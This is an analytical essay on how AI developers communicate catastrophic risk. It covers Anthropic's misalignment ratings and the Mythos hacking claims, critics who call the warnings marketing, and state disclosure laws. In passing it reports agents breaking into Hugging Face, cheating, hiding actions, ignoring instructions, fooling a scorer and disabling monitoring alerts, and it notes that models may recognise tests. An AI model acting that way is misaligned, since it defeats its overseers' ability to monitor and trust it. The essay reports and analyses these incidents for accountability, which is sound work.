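Anthropic's August risk report, for example, supports the rating on misalignment with an argument of nearly 60 pages, not counting an appendix on monitoring. It includes definitions, the eight numbered claims, a list of limitations and a review by Claude. Outside reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published six days before Anthropic filed its prospectus. Their review was "relatively lightweight",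 and they worked from the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some of their methodology in response to its comments.

The report and the estimate also differ in scope. Anthropic was assessing the danger from models that existed in August, while Hubinger was thinking about the next ten years, including systems nobody has built. The risk can be low now and still be high over a decade. Suppose the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000 this year and doubled every year after that. Over ten years the total would be about 10%, although any honest report in the first few years would call the risk low. The gap between the rating and Hubinger's estimate therefore does not show that Anthropic was hiding his view or that its rating was wrong.

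His estimate should still be treated as more than a private opinion. He runs the team whose job is to solve the problem, and he wrote "we", although it is unclear whether he meant his team, the company or researchers in general. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but argues that it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen models the public has not. When the people who control a company publicly express a view about its main product, it is also rather hard to separate that view from the company's. Anthropic's co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and some of them signed the July letter on pacing AI.

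Anthropic could have dealt with this openly by reporting the disagreement without adopting a number. For example, it could have written: "We have no agreed estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Our chief executive has put it at 10% to 25%, and the head of our alignment science team at more than 10% within ten years. Some of our staff think these figures are far too high." The last sentence would need checking, but the first two rest on public remarks. This passage should be easier to defend in court than a probability from the company itself, because it makes no forecast on the company's behalf. It would also help with the *Omnicare* problem, since investors would know about internal views that conflict with any reassuring opinion elsewhere in the filing.

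A staff survey would be better than statements from a few well-known employees. The company could ask all its researchers one precise question, let them answer anonymously, and publish the range of answers with the main reasons given for high and low ones. The response rate would matter too, because a median from 40 volunteers out of 1,000 would mean very little.

Such a survey would have biases. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, which would raise the figures, but the most worried may refuse to join or may leave, as Coxon did, which would lower them. Employees who own shares might be less candid. Newspapers would report the median as the company's official forecast, however carefully Anthropic explained that it was not. That is a drawback, but the same thing happened to Hubinger's estimate without a survey, and readers could not tell whether most of his colleagues agreed with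 him or only a few did.

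## Whether companies exaggerate the danger

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that the fears of people building AI were "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answered that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping for trillion-dollar share sales. Investors who pay that much want the most powerful technology in history, and a warning that it could kill everyone makes it sound powerful.

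### What companies could gain from fear

Other critics think fear brings in money more directly. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their work could end humanity are also saying it matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx agrees in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that such predictions impress investors, and adds that they generate press.

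Regulation could also help the largest companies. If governments required a licence for every powerful model, OpenAI could afford the lawyers and testers, but a start-up might not be able to. Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, sees the industry's calls for regulation as attempts to set its own standards. His colleague Amba Kak says that doomsday warnings let companies present themselves as the only ones able to solve problems they created.

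Some critics also say that warnings of catastrophe distract from the harm AI already does. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) complains that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. The linguist Emily Bender made much the same point about "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation" in a BBC article of 29 April 2026, "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

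The most detailed version of the claim that companies exaggerate the danger comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI executives, who talk about harm that has not happened yet, with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He observes that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophes.

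Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events in European politics. A 2021 European Commission document listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for making that risk "a global priority". By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had repeated the statement's words and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

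This order of events suggests that the warnings weakened the law, but doesn't show it. ChatGPT also appeared between 2021 and 2023 and changed how many people thought about AI, and the EU still passed the Act in 2024. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives planned the strategy. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

Companies can exaggerate in technical documents as well as in speeches. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) discusses a story from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, in which the model persuaded a human worker to solve a test meant to keep out robots. OpenAI left out the experimenters' prompts and interventions, and this omission made the model look more independent than it was.

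### The April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe once such abilities spread.

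Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It also published the prices participants would pay once the free use ran out.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the announcement "a marketing post". She told the Observer that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate, meaning the share of reported flaws that are not real. Without that rate, "thousands" could mean a breakthrough or a lot of wasted work for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on a security blog,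 adds that the 244-page system card contains no count of the flaws.

Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details. By convention, security researchers wait about 90 days before publicly describing a flaw, to allow time for a fix. In Anthropic's technical post of the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and that this made some claims "difficult to verify". They published a digital fingerprint of some of the hidden findings, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic had them in April. But the convention still allows a company to publish an overall false-positive rate.

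The technical post was also more cautious about severity. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain the thousands of flaws were as serious as the model had rated them. Human contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them, and the researchers gave an estimate for the rest that assumed they were similar. Anthropic's main announcement stated this estimate as fact, which made it more alarming than the technical post.

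### What testers and maintainers found

Independent tests soon confirmed that the model was unusually good at attacking computer systems. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to take over a simulated company network from start to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the 32-step attack, which would take a person about 20 hours. However, the network had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say whether it would succeed against a well-protected company.

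In May, the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 3 of 10, which meant a competitor had already matched the April result.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Anthropic had praised the two skills together. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

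The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic was also paying for a lot of extra searching. Older models might have done that searching nearly as well. The maintainers of curl, which is very heavily checked software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'".

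This counts against the strongest sceptics. Newport suggested in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos might be little more than Anthropic's previous model tuned for a handful of tests. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who now runs an AI company, dismissed the reaction as "drama" and said smaller or cheaper models could get similar results. He was partly right about finding flaws, but GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos at exploiting them.

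Anthropic's claim about severity has held up much less well. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8% real, but those 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the figure may reflect only the best candidates. The model had rated eight of the published flaws as critical, and only one kept that rating after review.

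Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found the same pattern in a larger set of findings. The model rated 91.5% of them as critical or high, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells information about security flaws, but he took his figures from Anthropic's public ledger.

This gap seems surprising because Anthropic's contractors had agreed with the model so often. It probably arose because severity depends on how people use the software. In one case the model described a flaw as critical, but an attacker would have needed a privileged internal password to exploit it, and the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10. Maintainers may also prefer to think their own mistakes are minor. Anthropic seems to have overstated the severity, though perhaps because it trusted its model and its contractors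 too much.

The published totals remain hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) counts a finding as a true positive even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers decline to fix it. In November the company lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated one another. Schneier (2026) complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was in effect saying "trust us". Anthropic blames the slow repairs on a shortage of people to check the findings. That is plausible, but Schneier was right about the lack of detail.

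Security professionals thought the danger was smaller than the headlines suggested. In The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), one said that the bigger problem was handling the large number of newly found flaws, but accepted that Mythos needed less skilled instructions than older models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made Anthropic's general warning look more reasonable, but Khlaaf replied that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents.

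### What Altman and Amodei have said over time

If executives use warnings as advertising, the warnings should change with what the company needs to sell. The Future of Life Institute has collected dated statements by several chief executives, including most of the Sam Altman statements in this table. The last Altman statement comes from Scribner (2026), *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*.

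| Date | Audience | Altman's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The public | AI will "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world" |
| 2023 | The public | The danger is "lights out for all of us"; signs the extinction statement |
| 2023 | US Senate | Congress should require federal licences and outside audits |
| May 2025 | US Congress | Requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for US leadership in AI |
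| 2025 | The public | Living through the arrival of superhuman AI will feel "impressive but manageable" |
| September 2026 | The public | Humans could lose control of AI, or a few people could use it to gain enormous power |

Altman's warnings grew weaker between 2023 and 2025, while OpenAI became a very large business. This counts against the simplest version of the marketing argument, because the company needed far more money in 2025 than in 2015. A critic could answer that the warnings helped OpenAI attract attention when it was small, but became a nuisance once legislators took them seriously. Altman's change of position on licensing fits that explanation. He may also have become less worried after seeing how people used ChatGPT.

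OpenAI never dropped the subject entirely. In November 2025 it wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". By September 2026 Altman's warnings were stronger again, and he gave equal weight to the concentration of power and loss of control. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also welcomed a federal safety framework. That doesn't necessarily contradict his 2025 testimony, since a framework might not require companies to get approval before each release. The timing fits both explanations, because OpenAI had just had its worst safety incident and was considering a share sale.

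Dario Amodei has been more consistent. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites the record of a 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed superintelligence destroying humanity. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety.

As head of Anthropic, Amodei has warned of new dangers without dropping his earlier warnings. In July 2023 he told Congress that AI could enable people to create biological weapons within two to three years. That period has now passed, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that its best models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help with such weapons. Only Anthropic vouches for this, but Amodei did give a timeframe against which his forecast can be checked. In 2025 he said that AI might eliminate half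 of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. This may be the best example of a warning that also works as an advertisement, since employers could easily be interested in a product that replaces junior staff.

Some executives with just as much AI to sell have played down the danger. Google's Sundar Pichai told a summit in Paris in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of extinction "complete B.S." If fear reliably sold AI, Google and Meta would probably use it too, but they already had enormous advertising businesses and so had less need than a young company to convince investors that AI would change everything.

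### How both charges can be true

A company can play down some risks and exaggerate others, so both charges can be true. It can talk about extinction in an essay and leave its chatbot's everyday failures out of an advertisement. An admission about last month might lose the company a lawsuit, which a forecast about 2035 is unlikely to do. De and colleagues found this pattern in company documents, which covered future responsibilities much more than accountability for harm already done.

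In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf accuses Anthropic of the same imbalance. She says that since its first safety policy, the company has worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about current problems, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

The pattern doesn't hold in every channel. In formal documents, the large publicly traded developers that Saeri and colleagues studied (not including Anthropic or OpenAI) acknowledged discrimination far more often than misalignment.

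Warnings also differ in how well they advertise the product. A company that says its model can break into almost anything may frighten customers, but it is also telling them that the model is capable. Admitting that it cannot make the model do what it wants is a much worse advertisement. In April Anthropic made the first kind of claim about Mythos Preview's hacking, and rated the risk from the model's own misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. The marketing argument explains that combination fairly well, but not why OpenAI later published evidence that its agents had cheated, hidden things and ignored instructions.

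Alexander thinks the marketing argument is "clearly false", and his best evidence is that people with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. So the companies did not invent the fear. But he overstates his case when he says company staff are "no more likely" than outsiders to raise the alarm, because he offers no comparable survey of staff.

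Alexander and Serazio also address different questions. Amodei's record since 2013 is good evidence that he believes what he says about extinction, but we can learn little from it about Altman, and nothing about whether Anthropic had really found thousands of serious flaws. Serazio says that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. He may well be right, but a true warning is not an exaggeration just because it attracts investors. To show exaggeration, a critic needs evidence that the company described the danger in stronger terms than its knowledge or beliefs supported.

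### Telling a warning from an advertisement

Defenders of the companies reply that warnings hurt the companies by inviting regulation, putting off cautious customers and annoying politicians. In 2014, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg tried to persuade Elon Musk to tone down his warnings because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. Amodei issued a statement that month on Anthropic's commitment to American leadership in AI.

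A warning is more believable when a company gives something up to make it, but the sacrifice can be hard to measure. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, giving up sales to the general public, and paid for other organisations to use it. But this also introduced the model to some of the world's richest companies, which would later pay for it. In March 2023 Musk and others signed a letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models. Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives who signed it paused.

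Private statements would be better evidence. Most of what Altman has told investors is not public, but it would show whether he described the same dangers to them in 2025 as he did to the public in 2023. If a company's sales staff assured a bank that a model was safe to run unsupervised in the same week that the chief executive said nobody could control such models, at least one of them was misleading somebody. Internal messages could also show whether researchers objected to an alarming figure before the communications staff published it, or had asked for stronger wording and been overruled.

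Many of the claims that make the warning of human extinction from AI persuasive are easier to check than the warning itself, which no document can settle. By Help Net Security's latest count, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the possible flaws Mythos found. Anthropic could ask an outside firm to pick 200 of them at random and publish how many are real. A result near 90% would probably be accurate to within about four percentage points. Anthropic would have to explain what it had meant by "thousands" if the result were near 40%.

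## What candid communication would require

Until 2026, AI developers in the United States could decide how much to tell the public about the risks of their models. California law now requires some disclosure, New York law will from January, and several large developers, including OpenAI, have signed an EU code of practice with similar duties. These rules set a minimum for candour. Most proposals for going further come from people who want to check a company's reasoning as well as read its conclusions.

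### What the laws demand

California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, the law places its heaviest duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any important change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators.

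The law defines a catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Harm to a thousand chatbot users in separate conversations would probably fall outside this definition.

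New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's wording. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets a starting date of 1 January 2027.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office a full safety report on each of their most powerful models. They have to publish only a summary, and only as far as that helps to assess or reduce serious risks.

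| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| Risk assessments | Public summary with each new model | Public summary with each new model | Full report to the AI Office, sometimes a public summary |
| Incident reports | To the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To the state within 72 hours, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
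| False statements | Illegal if they mislead about catastrophic risk in a way that matters, unless made reasonably and in good faith | Same as California | The AI Act penalises misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests for information |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and whatever other laws require | Same as California | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
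| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws are most effective against withholding, because they require large developers to report on their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They also discourage softening, since a statement can mislead without being false. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time, so a prosecutor, like any other critic, would need evidence of what the company knew when it made the statement.

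These laws do much less to stop companies from burying risks or describing them in technical language. Companies must publish their summaries "clearly and conspicuously", but a system card of any length meets this requirement. SB 53 also requires a "short and plain statement" of what happened in an incident, but this goes in a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the report is exempt from the state's public records law.

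Both states let a company redact its published documents if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the original for five years.

California legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. According to an analysis by the Legislature, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. They also removed a duty to publish risk assessments of models that a developer uses only internally. Developers now send summaries of these assessments to the state, which keeps them confidential. New York made similar concessions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. But the act lets the office that administers it demand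 additional reports, including information about what happened after an incident.

### The first tests of California's law

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law does cover one kind of incident in which nobody is hurt: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. But the deception must also show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether the agents' attempts to fool a scorer qualified.

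The public would have learned little even if SB 53 had applied. OpenAI would have sent the state a confidential report, and from 2027 the state will produce an annual summary of such reports without naming the companies. OpenAI's own blog posts were far more informative than anything the law would have made public.

The law also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an accusation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI has failed to do so at least three times this year. In May, OpenAI published a framework promising to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. By mid-September it had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these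 tiers.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says the older policy doesn't assess loss of control, the danger the summer's incidents had made most prominent.

The accusation looks fairly strong. If OpenAI had assessed the risk of losing control of Astra under its new framework, SB 53 would have required it to summarise the result. If it had not done the assessment, it would have broken the framework. OpenAI may have a good answer, for example that its system cards cover the same material under other headings. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum fine of $1 million would be small. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that these duties cover.

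California did sue OpenAI in November, but the cover of the complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. Unfair competition claims in California can rest on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still come into the case. Attorney General Rob Bonta had already served a subpoena, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the allegations are true, even a state with legal powers has struggled to learn how often the company lost control of its agents.

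### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks much of the current discussion about checking companies' safety claims is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether its training simply taught it to do well on such tests.

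Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence, and to publish as much of it as they can. She calls this "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust that an investigator was not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

She expects three benefits. The first is that companies would learn from each other. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so their researchers read each other's system cards and risk reports to learn how other companies train or monitor their models. Those documents rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method and test it.

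Second, scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards. At present they know too little to contribute much. Cotra thinks they would strike a different balance between safety and speed, because a catastrophe would harm them too, but they would gain much less than company employees from going faster.

The third benefit is that other people could judge the investigators. If an investigator reports only a verdict, nobody else can tell whether the investigation was any good, and a company could exploit this by choosing a friendly investigator. If investigators have to publish their evidence and methods, other people can find the weak arguments.

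Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible, since investigators have limited time and companies will want to redact trade secrets. She and her colleagues described their methods in the Hugging Face report but did not publish their prompts or code. She still thinks that a careful reader's interpretation of the report is "about as good as mine". Readers seem worse placed than that, because OpenAI limited how much of the models' raw reasoning the report could quote. They also can't see the instructions given to the AI model that read most of the transcripts, and those instructions could have affected what it found.

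Her proposal would help scientists far more than the public. A hospital manager will not read 91 pages about AI agents, however good the evidence, and still needs somebody to explain what the evidence means for the hospital.

### Explaining the conclusion, and the reason for building AI at all

Companies also need to explain their evidence. Transformer reports that experts want companies to share test results, forecasts and the findings of people who tried to make a model misbehave. But it quotes an analyst who had read OpenAI's results for its o1-preview model and could not tell whether the model met the company's definition of "high risk". The analyst doubted whether OpenAI could tell either. A useful report therefore has to include the results, the company's reasons for interpreting them as it does, and what result would have led to a different conclusion.

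A developer that rates the risk from misalignment as low could announce, for example, that it will raise the rating if the model tampers with its activity log in more than one in 10,000 real tasks. Outsiders could then hold the company to this. A cynical company could choose a limit it knew its model would never reach, but critics could at least point out that the limit was too lenient.

A reader might also ask why a company that fears its own technology is building it. In his 2023 post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, Peter Barnett argued that developers should answer this question. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Barnett thought trying to build it was a very bad idea, but he listed several reasons that might make the attempt more defensible. A company might believe that a less careful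 competitor or another country would otherwise build AGI first, or that researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them.

Barnett drafted a statement for companies to use. In it, the company would admit that AGI "could cause human extinction", explain which circumstances make building AGI the best option anyway, and name specific, verifiable observations that would make the company consider stopping.

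This would give the public the company's argument for taking the risk on everyone's behalf, which no test result can provide. One reader replied that OpenAI had already explained its reasons in its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, though it had not said what would make it stop. The weak point of Barnett's draft is that the company promises only to "strongly consider" stopping, the kind of phrase SaferAI later criticised in safety frameworks.

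Another reader suggested that each company publish a page with its views on the danger, and would have accepted even quite optimistic ones. This is easier to achieve, and an optimistic page would still be useful. If Google wrote that it considered extinction very unlikely and Anthropic wrote the opposite, legislators could ask both for their reasons.

### Starting from the reader, and publishing sooner

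Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend deciding who a report is for, and what decision it should help those people make, before deciding what to put in it. An investor and a charity defending human rights, for example, need different facts about the same company. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope advises it.

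Two people who have worked for decades on company reports about climate change and human rights want AI companies to adopt some habits from that field. They say reports should appear on a regular schedule and use the same methods every year, so that readers can compare a company with its competitors and with its own past. An occasional long essay by a chief executive doesn't allow these comparisons. They also think it often helps readers more to know where the real risks are and which executive or director is responsible for them than to read a list of the company's programmes.

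This advice is sensible, and applying it would have made Anthropic's rating changes during 2026 much easier to follow. Its main limitation is that much of the work behind it focuses on investors. No body like a stock exchange requires companies to report to bookkeepers or parents in a particular format. A company could also write an excellent report for each audience it chose and still overlook people who are affected by its models but aren't customers.

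Candour also depends on timing. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public deserves to hear about a new ability closer to when a company notices it. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to others. The most capable model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the company would not have had to publish a report on it.

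When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it showed that a company can describe a dangerous ability without releasing the model to everyone. The announcement also illustrates the risks of sharing early findings, which are less reliable and easy to mistake for advertising. It would make sense to tell different people at different times. If a model found a new way to make a pathogen, the developer could tell biosecurity officials that day, and tell the public in general terms once someone had confirmed the result.

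### Six questions for any statement about risk

A reader can combine these proposals into a short test:

1. What exactly is the company claiming?
2. What evidence does it give?
3. How uncertain is it?
4. Who inside the company disagrees?
5. What did it leave out, and why?
6. What can the reader do about the risk?

Anthropic's "low" rating for the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos 5.2 is a good test case because the company has published so much about it. The table covers the system card and the August risk report, which contains the main argument for the rating.

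| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Claim | The risk in high-stakes settings is "low", where in April the overall risk from an earlier Mythos model was "very low" |
| Evidence | Nearly 60 pages of argument, with eight numbered claims |
| Uncertainty | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes; a critic found no real estimate of how much this matters |
| Disagreement | Reviews by Claude and by METR, neither of which is a record of what staff thought |
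| Omissions | A section on the scope of redactions |
| Action | The rating alone does not tell a customer how closely to supervise the model |

Anthropic does very well on evidence and reasonably well on omissions. It does worst on the last question, which matters most to customers. For example, a bank cannot tell from the word "low" whether it would be wise to leave the model running overnight.

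The answers are also spread over several long documents. Anthropic could have put a short version in its launch post, perhaps like this:

"We think this model is unlikely to cause a disaster by pursuing aims we did not give it. We base this on our tests, our experience with earlier models and a review of how we trained it. The model often suspected that we were testing it. We do not know how much this changed its behaviour, so it may be less safe than it looked. Of the [number] researchers who reviewed this rating, [number] would have set it higher. We have left out details of our monitoring that could help someone evade it. We recommend that anyone who lets the model work unattended limit which systems it can reach and keep a log that it cannot change."

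Anthropic would have to fill in the numbers and correct the sentence about monitoring if it had left out something else. The statement is a little over 100 words and contains no technical terms. The sentence about disagreement gives a count but no names, so that an employee could dissent without attracting press coverage.

A company could answer all six questions and still be wrong or lying. The test only makes a bad answer easier to notice, so somebody has to check the evidence.

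### Help for attackers

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it could get people killed by helping someone make a pathogen or evade a company's monitoring.

The usual remedy is to publish in layers. The public gets a short statement, specialists get a long report with some redactions, and officials or vetted experts get the dangerous details. The redaction rules in California and New York fit this arrangement well. Companies can also publish digital fingerprints of the findings they hold back, as Anthropic did with unpatched security flaws.

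Publishing in layers has two weaknesses. First, the company decides what is dangerous to publish. It has to describe each redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and neither state requires anyone outside the company to compare the published version with the original. Second, the short version can be more reassuring than the long one. OpenAI's overview of Astra, for example, omitted the warning that the model might recognise tests. A company could address this by having the people who wrote the long report approve the short one.

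Much of what critics want companies to disclose would not help an attacker. For example, knowing that four of a company's 20 reviewers thought a rating was too low would not help anyone build a weapon.

### Trade secrets

Companies spend billions of dollars on methods that a competitor could copy from a detailed enough report. A commenter on Transformer's article also worried about leaks to hostile states, and complained that calls for transparency had become "something of a mantra". The commenter wanted to know which kinds of outside audit work when auditors have signed confidentiality agreements.

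The METR and Redwood inquiry is a partial answer, since the investigators saw material that OpenAI would never have published and still reported much that was unflattering. But OpenAI set the terms, and the more a company redacts, the more readers must rely on the investigators' judgement, which is what Cotra hopes to avoid. A legal right of access would make investigators less dependent on a company's goodwill, but New York dropped compulsory audits from its law.

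The objection is also weaker when the secret is how a company keeps a model under control. A company has an obvious interest in hiding how it made a model more capable, but it has less reason to hide a control method that works, because everyone is safer if competitors copy it. The two kinds of secret can be hard to separate, since the same training often affects both capability and control.

### Legal exposure

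A company that admits a fault gives its opponents evidence. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Bonta cites the company's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

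SB 53 might encourage silence. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that a company can avoid making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk by not talking about it, especially in interviews and blog posts. This is a fair concern about executives' remarks, but it applies less to new models, because the law requires large developers to publish their risk assessments.

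The good-faith exception to SB 53's ban on false statements is meant to reassure companies that they will not be fined for an honest mistake. However, it applies only to that ban, and does not stop a state from quoting a company's admissions in a lawsuit under another law. It also protects some understatement of risk, because a company can say that it sincerely believed the milder version.

A law could reduce the fine for a company that reports a problem promptly. SB 53 bases the fine on how severe the violation was and does not list coming forward as a factor. Full immunity for anything a company discloses would go too far, since a company could then escape responsibility for harm by confessing to it.

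### Public alarm

Some people worry that blunt statements would frighten the public or, as one reader of Barnett's post put it, make customers think the company is crazy. Fear can do harm if it leads people to reject a useful medical tool because of an unrelated danger.

But some alarm may be justified. Cotra writes that some researchers and leaders in the industry now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to warrant slowing development soon. If they are right, a company that kept the public calm would be leaving it badly informed and making a political decision on its behalf.

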